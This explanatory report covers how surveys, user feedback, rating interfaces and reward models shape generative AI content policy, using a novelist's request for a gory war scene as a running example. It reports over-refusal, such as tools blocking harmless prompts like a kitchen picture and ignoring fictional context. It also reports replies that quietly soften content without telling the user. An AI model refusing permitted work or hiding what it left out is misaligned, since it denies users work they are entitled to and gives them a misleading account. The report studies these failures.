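# Using User Preferences and Feedback to Set Generative AI Content Policy: Methods and Limits

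## What is a content policy for generative AI, and where can users influence it?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video from a person's instructions. A content policy is the set of rules, written or trained in, that determines what such a system will and will not produce. Every company that offers one of these systems to the public has a content policy, since even a decision to block nothing is a policy. Some rules are public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a behaviour document that describes how their models should act. Other rules exist only in training data and filtering software, and users discover them by triggering them.

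Companies gather users' opinions about these rules through surveys, rating screens, public consultations and records of use. How they can use this feedback depends on which part of the policy it can influence and exactly what users were judging.

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a battlefield scene with graphic descriptions of wounds. The system may decline entirely, write a toned-down version, or write the scene in full. A refusal is a reply in which the system declines all or part of a request. A toned-down scene can therefore be a refusal too, though the novelist may not notice if the system doesn't say it has softened the text. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the policy, properly applied, would allow.

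Whether refusing the novelist would be an over-refusal depends on the wording of the rule. In the October version of the Model Spec, its document on model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models not to generate extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where it is appropriate. A war novel looks like an artistic context, so a flat refusal would probably break OpenAI's policy. A refusal would have been easier to defend under the first draft, from May 2024. The passage of that draft that appears in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* listed extreme gore as unsuitable for a professional setting, with no exemption for art. OpenAI also treats needless refusals as errors. In one Model Spec example, a short, balding professor asks the model to make fun of him, and "Sorry, I can't assist with that" is listed as a bad reply.

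A default is what the system does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. A fixed limit is a rule that no user setting or instruction can change. OpenAI sorts its rules into five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users can easily override guidelines. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root or system rule. The gore rule is a system-level rule, so OpenAI can vary it by product or by the user's age, but the novelist can't switch it off. She can, however, show that her request falls under the exception.

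### How a company enforces its policy

A behaviour document is only one layer of enforcement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes usage policies, custom instructions, memory and monitoring.

The novelist meets the layers in roughly this order. When she opened her account, she accepted usage terms that list forbidden uses and allow the company to suspend her. When she sends a request, a filter may check it before the model answers. The model's training then shapes its reply, which a filter may also check before she sees it. These filters are often AI models themselves. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", which are versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once during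 a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, blocklists, human review and hash-matching among the company's methods. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

Training is the layer that uses large amounts of human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare possible replies to the same request. The developer uses these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would score a reply. The reward model then scores the main system's answers to many more requests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters keep preferring toned-down depictions of battlefields, the system will learn to tone down battlefields, including ones that no rater ever saw. The raters may also work from written rules. For example, OpenAI intended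 its first draft of the Model Spec, reproduced as OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec*, partly as guidance for the people who label data for RLHF.

Because the layers are separate, the same refusal can have different causes that need different fixes. If a blocklist flagged the word "severed", someone has to edit the blocklist. If the model has learnt to avoid blood, rewriting the behaviour document will change nothing until the company retrains the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text and can produce behaviour that nobody intended.

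### Three routes from user to policy

One way for users to influence content policy is to help shape the written rules. OpenAI accepts comments on the Model Spec through a feedback form, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Early results led to some changes, though OpenAI conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It has since invested in a public-input exercise it calls collective alignment. OpenAI still makes the final decision, and staff from several departments approve each update. Change can be slow. According to OpenAI's commentary on its gore rule, many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" after the May 2024 draft, and in October 2025 the company was still exploring how to provide one.

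Users can also supply a training signal by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by working as paid raters. Developers can use this data in training. The novelist's click has very little effect by itself and doesn't record her reasons, and she can't tell whether it changed anything.

Users have the most direct influence through personal settings. Custom instructions, or a sentence at the start of the conversation, immediately change the replies that one user gets. They don't affect anyone else's replies, and they work only within the fixed limits.

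People's feedback can also be about the rule for everyone, the replies they want for themselves, or a particular reply they have seen. The novelist might think that a chatbot should keep gore mild unless someone asks for more. She can also want the scene in full for her own book without contradicting herself. If she dislikes the toned-down scene she was given, it may be because the wounds are missing or because the prose is flat.

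Users' opinions about how the AI should respond to everyone should inform the written rules, their preferences about their own replies should inform personal settings, and their reactions to replies should inform training. Companies make errors when they treat one of these as another. For example, a company would be wrong to treat a thumbs-down on flat prose as support for more gore in other people's conversations. Similarly, a survey answer from someone who would never ask for a war scene is poor evidence of what novelists need.

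### What users of 14 tools could see and do

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines these arrangements from the user's side in two studies. For the first, the team collected the published policies of 14 web-based tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Midjourney. All the tools came from companies with US headquarters. The team saved 51 web pages in September and December 2024, and 44 of them contained moderation rules. At least two people labelled the passages in every document by topic. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate a measure of agreement between coders.

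The companies wrote a good deal about what they forbid. Thirteen of the 14 tools had explicit rules about outputs, ten had rules about inputs, and twelve had rules about what users do with the outputs. All 14 had rules against getting around the restrictions. But the rules were scattered across terms of service, usage policies and help pages, and only CivitAI, an image-generation site, gathered its rules on forbidden content in one place. The companies also explained little about why they moderate, beyond general statements about safety and responsible development.

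The policies covered enforcement in even less detail. Seven tools' policies mentioned automated filters and five mentioned human reviewers, mostly without elaborating. Twelve made users liable for both their inputs and the outputs, which is a heavy responsibility because users cannot fully predict what a tool will generate.

Users had few ways to report output or contest decisions. Copyright complaints aside, five of the 14 tools described a way to report bad output. Five clearly described an appeals process outside the legal system, and most of these covered account restrictions rather than blocked prompts or removed images. Only three invited feedback from users who thought a content decision was wrong. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

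For the second study, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums, covering six of the tools, in October 2024 for words such as "censor", "ban", "filter" and "refuse". They read the 5,185 resulting posts by hand and kept 1,123 that discussed moderation in general or in creative work. They then coded a random sample of 130 of these posts and their 3,839 comments.

Users' posts described all six tools blocking plainly malicious requests, and praised the moderation of three. But users of five tools reported blocks on harmless requests. One Midjourney user, for example, could not get a picture of a kitchen because "cutting board" contains "cutting". Users also reported inconsistent decisions for five tools. Copilot's image generator, for example, blocked a picture of a wedding between Batman and Catwoman but allowed one between two other superheroes.

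The one complaint users made about every tool was that it disregarded context. They ran into trouble with horror, fantasy, historical material and romance. One argued that a story set in medieval times will probably contain violence and can still be good. A ChatGPT user had a different problem with a fight scene. No filter blocked it, but whenever anything bad happened to the hero, he would "instantly rebound with great courage". Gao and colleagues attribute such softened writing mainly to training that steers models towards widely accepted views, so appealing a moderation decision would not have helped.

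After a block, users often could not find out what they had done wrong. Some asked the chatbot, which gave poor answers, since a model may not have access to a separate filter's reason for blocking a request. Users of three tools complained about appeals. One lost an OpenAI account over image requests and waited five months to get it back. Another received so many warnings that they stopped trying ideas and then stopped using the tool. Users who leave also stop giving the company feedback.

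These results are good evidence of what kinds of failure occur, but weak evidence of how often each one happens. The search terms bias the sample towards people with a grievance. "Five of six tools" means that the complaint came up for five tools, not that most of their users share it. The sample also leans towards ChatGPT, whose main forum supplied more than half of the comments, while Perplexity, an AI search tool, supplied three. The researchers had to take users' word that a prompt was harmless. Their finding that moderation generally stops malicious requests is even weaker, because people whose malicious requests succeed have little reason to post about it.

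Gao and colleagues recommend putting all the rules on a single page, explaining which criterion a request may have breached and at what stage, and providing a working appeal process. Where a system may be wrong to block something, they recommend that it issue a warning, mask the content or produce a modified version instead. A modified version would give the novelist a toned-down scene rather than a refusal, which is better as long as the system shows her what it left out. They also suggest filters that users can adjust to the task, with safeguards against abuse and misuse by minors.

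### Appeals and input since 2024

Companies have since published more about appeals, nearly all of it about accounts. Anthropic (2025) opened a "Transparency Hub" in February 2025 with its first periodic figures on bans and appeals. For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million banned accounts and 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. For January to June 2026, it reported 11.4 million bans and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11 per cent) succeeded. The higher success rate could come from more mistaken bans or from more generous review. These figures do not measure over-refusal, because Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to content, such as signing up from an unsupported country.

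Anthropic's and OpenAI's published appeals procedures do not cover a single refused reply. Anthropic offers a form for banned accounts and an email address for disputed warnings. OpenAI accepts appeals against enforcement actions, which it lists as including account restrictions, warnings and limits on sharing, but not refusals in conversation. For users in the United Kingdom, it aims to finish reviewing appeals and complaints within ten business days. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a user reported that the safety system had rejected an image request as sexual and referred them to the help site, where they found no way to appeal. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the published procedures.

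Users can now report harmful output from within ChatGPT, but reporting helps only if OpenAI responds. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, drew harmful replies from ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported them. CCDH titled its account *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

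European law may add outside pressure. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The duties they list do not include letting users appeal a refused reply. The designation is also based on ChatGPT's search function, while the novelist makes her request in the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

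## What do people say AI systems should not produce?

Asking people is the most direct way to learn what they want an AI system to refuse. Researchers use closed questions, where respondents rate or select prewritten statements, and open questions, where they answer in their own words. Researchers using either method find wide support for preventing harm, but much less agreement about which outputs are harmful.

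### Rating four aims of moderation

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States, which used closed questions. Respondents were recruited from online panels, with quotas for age and gender in both countries, region in Germany and party in the US. They rated "how important the following criteria are for you when choosing AI-enabled services" from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

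Each of the four criteria described an aim in one sentence. Accuracy meant that the service consistently gives reliable information. Safety meant measures to stop the AI "generating or promoting illegal, dangerous, or harmful content". Bias mitigation meant trying to reduce biases so that the AI treats different groups fairly. The fourth aim, which the researchers called "aspirational imaginaries", was for the AI to encourage positive social values and portray society as it could be.

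| Aim | Mean, US | Mean, Germany | US lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.82 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | 0.26 |
| Bias mitigation | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.65 |
| Aspirational imaginaries | 4.55 | 4.43 | none detected |

The last column adjusts for differences in age, gender, education, politics, AI use and support for free speech. Americans rated accuracy highest and Germans rated safety highest. All eight averages are above the midpoint of 4, but respondents could rate everything highly without giving anything up.

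Jungherr and Rauchfleisch link the higher American ratings to greater exposure to AI. In Germany, 26.8 per cent of respondents never used AI applications, compared with 10.8 per cent in the US. They may be right, but two countries are too few to separate exposure from other national differences, including how people use rating scales.

In Germany, people who supported free speech more strongly also gave higher safety ratings, by 0.21 points for each extra point on the free-speech scale. This is surprising because supporters of free speech might be expected to resist limits on AI output. In the US there was no relationship. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured support for free speech with two statements, one of which was that people should be able to express any idea publicly, however controversial. They suggest that people may not regard AI output as equivalent to human speech. Some people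 also give high ratings to every item in a survey, which would produce the same pattern. In addition, the question was about choosing a service, and someone who opposes censorship can still prefer a product with safety measures for their own use.

AI use showed a similar difference between the countries. In Germany, heavier users gave higher ratings to all four aims, while in the US they did so only for aspirational imaginaries. Neither country's results suggest that frequent users want safety measures removed. Women rated safety about half a point higher than men, a bigger difference than between the countries. But together these characteristics explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in safety ratings, so a company could not predict a user's view from them.

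### What people ask for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed open answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The answers come from PRISM, a dataset that also contains the same people's ratings of chatbot replies. Respondents imagined they were instructing an AI model and described in two to five sentences what it "should consistently exhibit" and, if they liked, what behaviour or content they did not want to see. All were English-speaking crowdworkers, and coverage of the Global South was limited.

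To turn these answers into numbers, one researcher read them all and labelled 400 without preset categories to see which themes appeared. The team then adapted an existing list of human values to chatbots. For each value, the researcher marked an answer 1 if the respondent wanted it, −1 if they wanted the opposite and 0 if the answer was mixed or unclear. The researcher left values blank if the answer did not mention them. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and a language model coded the full set for comparison.

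The two people agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The published figure is an average over all the values, but a rough calculation shows what it could mean for one of them. Suppose each coder finds a value in 11 per cent of answers. They would agree on about 80 per cent of answers by chance, mostly by leaving the same answers unmarked. A kappa of 0.5 then means that they agree on about 90 per cent of answers, but of every 11 answers that the first coder marked, the second would have marked only about six. The percentages that follow are therefore approximate, especially the smaller ones.

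Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of respondents, and no other value reached 25 per cent. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Many simply asked for facts. Others wanted all sides of a question, or expert consensus with sources, and some wanted unpopular truths without "political correctness". This last group was partly asking for fewer restrictions, so a company can't treat the 49 per cent as a single instruction.

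People who ask for truthful replies may also fail to recognise them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes.

Guardrails, meaning moderation and restrictions on what the AI will say, came up in 11 per cent of answers. Of the 162 people who mentioned them, 65 per cent wanted guardrails, 23 per cent rejected them and 11 per cent had mixed or unclear views. This means that about 7 per cent of the whole sample asked for guardrails and 2.5 per cent rejected them. People who didn't mention guardrails were not necessarily indifferent, because the researchers used a separate category for keeping people free from danger. In that category, 21 per cent made requests, often for the same reasons that others gave for wanting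 guardrails.

Respondents with mixed views are the most useful to content policy writers because they described what had gone wrong. Some reported that a system had flagged their fiction. Others wanted to adjust how restrictive the AI was, or to override a restriction after a warning. One respondent was frustrated that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Those who rejected guardrails outright complained of "watered down" answers and censorship.

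Respondents also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if requested. One wrote that it should not use aggressive or abusive language "unless expressly requested". Others proposed fixed limits. One person said that the AI should never recommend anything illegal, while another said that it should never refuse to discuss a topic. The question encouraged some of these answers by inviting people to describe how the AI should adapt to contexts such as professional help or storytelling. The distinction still matters for policy, because someone who objects to abusive language by default may be content for another user to ask for it.

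### Views on particular outputs

Surveys about specific kinds of content are closer to the decisions companies face. The broadest covers 33 countries, and *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports its results. The polling firm YouGov and its partners ran the survey in October 2024 for The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank that campaigns for free expression. The AI questions were about what generative AI "should be able to create", according to a chart caption in The Wire, an Indian news site. They therefore concern a rule for everyone, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked what people look for in a service.

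The think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama, presented the international results in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article for FIRE, an American free-speech group. *Survey*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, includes some of the US figures.

Other surveys covered harm to real people. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports a poll of Americans on AI replicas of a person's voice or appearance. The technology news site DIGIT describes a British survey that included a scenario in which someone shares an intimate deepfake (a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person) after an argument. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), researchers asked people in 13 countries whether any aspects of their own culture "should NEVER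 be represented" in generative AI tools.

| Output or act | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI deepfakes of politicians | At most 38% approve in any of 33 countries; 21.5% in the US | FIRE; Reason |
| AI content that offends religious beliefs or insults the national flag | Fewer than half approve in every country | FIRE |
| AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness without permission | 84% of Americans want people protected | Boston University |
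| Sharing a sexual deepfake after an argument | 13% in the UK call it legally and morally acceptable; 9% are neutral | DIGIT |
| Aspects of the respondent's own culture | More than 20% in each of 13 countries name a limit; 30% or more in most | *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* |

In the 33-country survey, deepfakes of politicians got the least support of any content type. The two surveys about private individuals also found strong opposition to using a real person's likeness without consent. These results can't be strictly ranked because one measures approval of what an AI can create, another measures desire for legal protection, and the third measures judgments about an act of sharing. None of the three percentages covers sexual fiction with invented adult characters, which a company also needs a rule for.

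People are stricter about AI-generated content than about human speech. In a news report on the 33-country survey, Mchangama told Latham that a majority of Americans would allow insults to the flag, but far fewer would allow them in AI-generated content. This fits Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's suggestion that the public does not extend the privileges of human speech to AI output. Companies therefore can't simply use older surveys about free speech to decide what their AI systems should produce.

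National attitudes to free speech also don't reliably predict views on deepfakes. Madhyamam's *India ranks 24th in global free speech support index* lists Venezuela among the countries least tolerant of deepfakes of politicians, although Venezuelans are among the strongest supporters of free speech in general. It lists Indonesia among the most tolerant, although Indonesians are among the weakest supporters of free speech.

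Where around 30 per cent of people say that some cultural domains should be off limits, they are a sizeable minority rather than the "significant global consensus" that *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* describes. Those who said yes also had different limits in mind. Some named particular people or events, others worried about distortion of sacred texts, and one person objected to any image of people, so a company that enforced every limit would have to stop generating pictures of humans.

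Wording affects the results too. In a 2025 poll, FIRE asked Americans to weigh free speech in politics against protection from misinformation. *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports that 47 per cent put free speech first, even if some deceptive content gets through. According to Mchangama's article, 41 per cent put protection from misinformation first, so the title's "strongly support" overstates the result. Still, 47 per cent is more than twice the share of Americans who accepted politicians' deepfakes. The two results are compatible because the FIRE question mentioned a downside of restriction and asked what the law should do.

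### Why agreement on an aim does not settle a case

Almost everyone can support preventing "harmful content" because each respondent decides what the phrase covers. Skaaning and Krishnarajan found the same problem with free speech. People in most countries strongly supported it in the abstract, but support was lower and more divided for statements offensive to minorities or to the respondent's own religion. Reason reports that in the US, 76 per cent of Donald Trump's supporters would tolerate speech offensive to minorities, compared with 54 per cent of Kamala Harris's. Voters on both sides could give safety the same rating and still disagree about whether a chatbot should write a particular joke.

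A short survey question about deepfakes of politicians can fail to separate deception from satire. A respondent who opposes such deepfakes may be thinking of a fake video released the night before an election, but the question could also cover an obvious parody. Mchangama describes a German editor who received a suspended prison sentence for sharing a fake image of the interior minister holding a sign that said "I hate freedom of speech". A company can't infer what respondents would think of that image from the percentage who oppose "deepfakes of politicians".

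Closed questions can also combine things that a policy has to separate. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbot refusals, asked participants which kinds of request chatbots should refuse. One option, "dangerous or sensitive topics", covered illegal activity, physical harm and sexual content together. A participant who objected to bomb-making instructions but not to erotic fiction could not answer accurately. The same participants rated flat refusals far below full answers, so people who agree that chatbots should refuse a kind of request may not accept the refusals they receive.

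Open questions avoid these problems because respondents choose their own categories and can add exceptions. But respondents write only what comes to mind. The PRISM answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may not mention things they take for granted. Few people will think of war fiction, for example, unless someone raises it. Open answers can therefore reveal exceptions that a company has missed, but not how many people would accept each one. Closed questions can measure that for the exceptions they include.

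The novelist who wants her battlefield scene written in full could rate safety 7 out of 7 because she doesn't want a chatbot to help anyone build a weapon. Another person could give the same rating because they find graphic wounds disturbing, so identical answers would support opposite decisions about her scene. The surveys on particular outputs don't help much either, since the scene depicts no real person and insults no flag or religion. The PRISM respondent who accepted abusive language on request comes closest to her case, but that person was talking about language, not gore.

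To get an answer that applied to the novelist, researchers would have to tell respondents that an adult writing a war novel has explicitly asked the system to show the wounds. They would then offer the replies the system could give: the full scene, a toned-down version or a refusal. They would also need to ask whether respondents were choosing for themselves or for everyone, and whether a user should be able to change the result. Someone who picks the toned-down version for everyone might mean it as a default that the novelist could override, or as a fixed limit.

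## How do rating and ranking interfaces record a preference?

A preference interface is a screen on which people rate, rank or comment on possible replies. People judge an actual reply rather than a phrase such as "harmful content", so the task is less vague than a survey question. The format of their answers still affects what a company can learn from them.

### What each format captures

Suppose the novelist sees three replies to her request: the full battlefield scene, a toned-down version and a refusal. Here is how she might respond in six common formats.

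| Format | What the novelist does | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Gives the toned-down scene 40 out of 100 | Her reason, and whether her 40 equals someone else's |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the full scene over the toned-down one | How much better it is, and whether she finds either acceptable |
| Ranking | Puts the full scene first, the refusal second and the toned-down scene last | The distance between places |
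| Scored rubric | Gives the toned-down scene 5 out of 5 for style and 1 out of 5 for following instructions | Anything the rubric's designers did not list |
| Written reason | Writes "You left out the wounds" | Points she did not think to mention, and how much each one matters |
| Rewriting | Adds the wounds herself | Which of her changes were essential |

Written reasons and rewrites contain the most information, but they take the most effort, and someone has to interpret them. Pairwise choice takes the least effort but records the least information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction, attributes the popularity of pairwise choice to its simplicity and its fit with standard statistical models of choice. It also warns that raters work under time pressure and may reward a confident reply that is wrong.

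A pairwise choice records more when raters can mark a tie and say whether the better reply is slightly or significantly better. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of replies, has both options. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs, raters instead scored each reply from 1 to 5, and researchers can infer preferences from the differences in score. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The two datasets contain different replies, so the format may not explain the gap.

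The same researchers labelled the causes of a sample of these disagreements. In MultiPref, about a fifth of the sampled disagreements involved two different refusals. Raters can therefore disagree about how a system should refuse as well as whether it should.

### Rating replies in PRISM and requests in PluriHarms

The PRISM dataset combines several formats. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe how they collected it in late 2023. The participants first completed a survey, which included the open question that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later analysed. Most then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Each conversation went as follows:

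1. The participant typed an opening message and saw up to four replies from different models, out of 21 in the study. The researchers had told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.
2. The participant moved a slider for each reply between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.
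3. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which now gave two replies per turn for the participant to rate.
4. At the end, the participant rated statements such as "The response was well-written", first for how well the chosen model had done and then for how much this had mattered to the choice.
5. The participant wrote what was good, bad or missing, in 29 words on average.

Kirk and colleagues collected 68,371 scored replies. They chose sliders partly because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but can't do the reverse, and partly because ratings show how strongly someone prefers a reply. They acknowledge that sliders are more demanding, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may be another's 50. Participants' ratings of particular qualities were also only weakly related to what they had called important in the survey.

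Refusals lowered scores more than stock phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" did. But refusals, formatting and the other features the researchers tested explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate requests instead of replies. Each of the 100 participants, all in the United States, scored the same 150 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had answered helpfully and accurately. A question about the weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and a question about how to traffic children was the example for 100. Participants used their own values to place everything in between.

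To find borderline requests, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 versions, mostly from the middle of the range. The researchers excluded eight of the 108 participants for failing attention checks. The other 100 gave obviously harmful requests an average rating of 92 and obviously harmless ones an average of 7, so they understood the scale.

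Participants disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. To see whether a model could predict such judgements, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a participant's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. An error of 20 points could still easily put a request on the wrong side of a refusal threshold.

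Rating requests is practical because the judgements don't depend on which model answers, and because companies often apply filters to requests. But a rating of 60 doesn't show whether the participant would refuse the request, and the participants never compared a full answer with a toned-down one. For the novelist's scene, a company would need ratings of both the request and the replies.

### How choices become scores

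To train a reward model on pairwise choices, developers need a formula that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each reply a score, r, and calculates the probability that a person chooses reply A over reply B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters pick the full battlefield scene over the toned-down one. The best-fitting gap is the one that predicts 70 per cent:

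rA − rB = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Scores of 5 and 4.15 fit these choices exactly as well as scores of −5 and −5.85, so no particular score means "acceptable". If both replies broke the content policy, the raters would still have to pick one, and the reward model would learn to score that one higher. Pairwise choices can therefore rank a system's possible replies without showing which of them the policy should allow.

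The formula also involves an assumption about why people disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the assumption that each reply has an underlying value and that randomly chosen raters differ because each has a bias drawn from a particular bell-shaped distribution. Under this assumption, an even split means that the two replies are about equally good. But raters could also split evenly because half of them love a reply that the other half hates.

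Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. A reward model that scores each option still has to put one of the three on top.

### What a 70–30 split can mean

The model assigns a gap of 0.85 to any 70–30 split, however it came about. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between a mild shared preference, a lasting division and a lack of preference. By its formulas, all three groups below would choose the full scene 70 per cent of the time.

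| Raters | Give a different answer when asked again | Choose "no preference" if they can | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans mildly towards the full scene and picks it 70% of the time | 42% | 0% | Treat the disagreement as noise and follow the majority |
| 70% always want the full scene and 30% always want the toned-down one | 0% | 0% | Let users choose for themselves |
| 40% always want the full scene and 60% have no preference, so they pick at random | 30% | 60% | Find out more before deciding |

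A company can tell these groups apart by asking some raters the same question twice and offering a "no preference" button. It needs both because a group in which everyone has a preference, but some people waver, could also change 30 per cent of its answers the second time. The button would show that nobody in that group was indifferent.

The proof assumes that a rater's first and second answers are linked only by the rater's underlying preference. Real raters may remember what they said and repeat it, which would make their opinions look more settled than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

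According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, researchers need rankings of at least three replies to identify different types of rater from their choices. This is plausible because raters with the same first choice can rank the other replies differently. The novelist wants the full scene most but prefers a refusal to a softened scene. Someone else who wants the full scene most might put the refusal last. A single choice between the full and softened scenes wouldn't distinguish them.

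Actual reward models blur these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues trained several on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, some on the majority's choice and some on every rater's answer. The models favoured one reply about as firmly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. An existing model, Skywork, gave its preferred reply an average probability of 84 per cent where MultiPref raters agreed on a winner, and 76 per cent where most of them called the pair a tie. A system trained on such scores would learn to write confidently for one side. Zhang and colleagues got better results from reward models that predict a spread of scores for each reply, which helped them detect when people would disagree.

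A click also doesn't record how strong a preference is. A rater who would accept either scene and a rater who hates the toned-down one contribute one click each. If the interface does record strength, developers can use it in training. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two earlier methods, which in effect require a bigger score gap for a strong preference or give it more weight. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that without such information, a reward model fitted to many people's choices behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count. Such a model can underweight a minority with strong feelings.

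### How users rate refusals

All these methods try to measure people's preferences more accurately. A perfectly measured preference could still be a bad guide to what a system should allow, and the experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* shows why. In the experiment, 480 participants in the United States each rated eight replies, for 3,840 evaluations.

Each participant used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot they chose two topics and received a neutrally worded question on each, one with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. "What are some interesting experiments with household chemicals?" could come from a science teacher or from someone trying to create dangerous reactions. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, using five strategies:

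- Flat refusal: declines without elaboration.
- Explained refusal: declines and gives a reason.
- Redirection: declines but offers related, safer information.
- Partial compliance: gives general, deliberately vague information without admitting that anything is missing.
- Full compliance: answers the question completely.

In one group, the chatbots answered benign requests fully and used the other four strategies for malicious ones. In the other group, they did the reverse. Participants rated each reply on several 1-to-7 scales right after seeing it. The averages below follow from the study's regression results.

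| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

Compared with full compliance, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and raised frustration by 2.85 points. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points and raised frustration by 1.11 points, less than half the effect of a flat refusal on each measure.

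Participants favoured full compliance whatever their motive. The regression results imply an average satisfaction of about 5.7 for full answers to benign requests and 5.4 for full answers to malicious ones. Partial compliance got about 4.1 for either motive. Flat refusals got about 1.7 when the motive was benign and 2.4 when it was malicious, so people minded a refusal somewhat less if they had a bad motive. The paper concludes the opposite, but its analysis can't support that. The regression can't separate the effects of the motive and the reply from the effect of whether the chatbot had treated the motive correctly, because in this design the motive and the reply completely determine whether it had.

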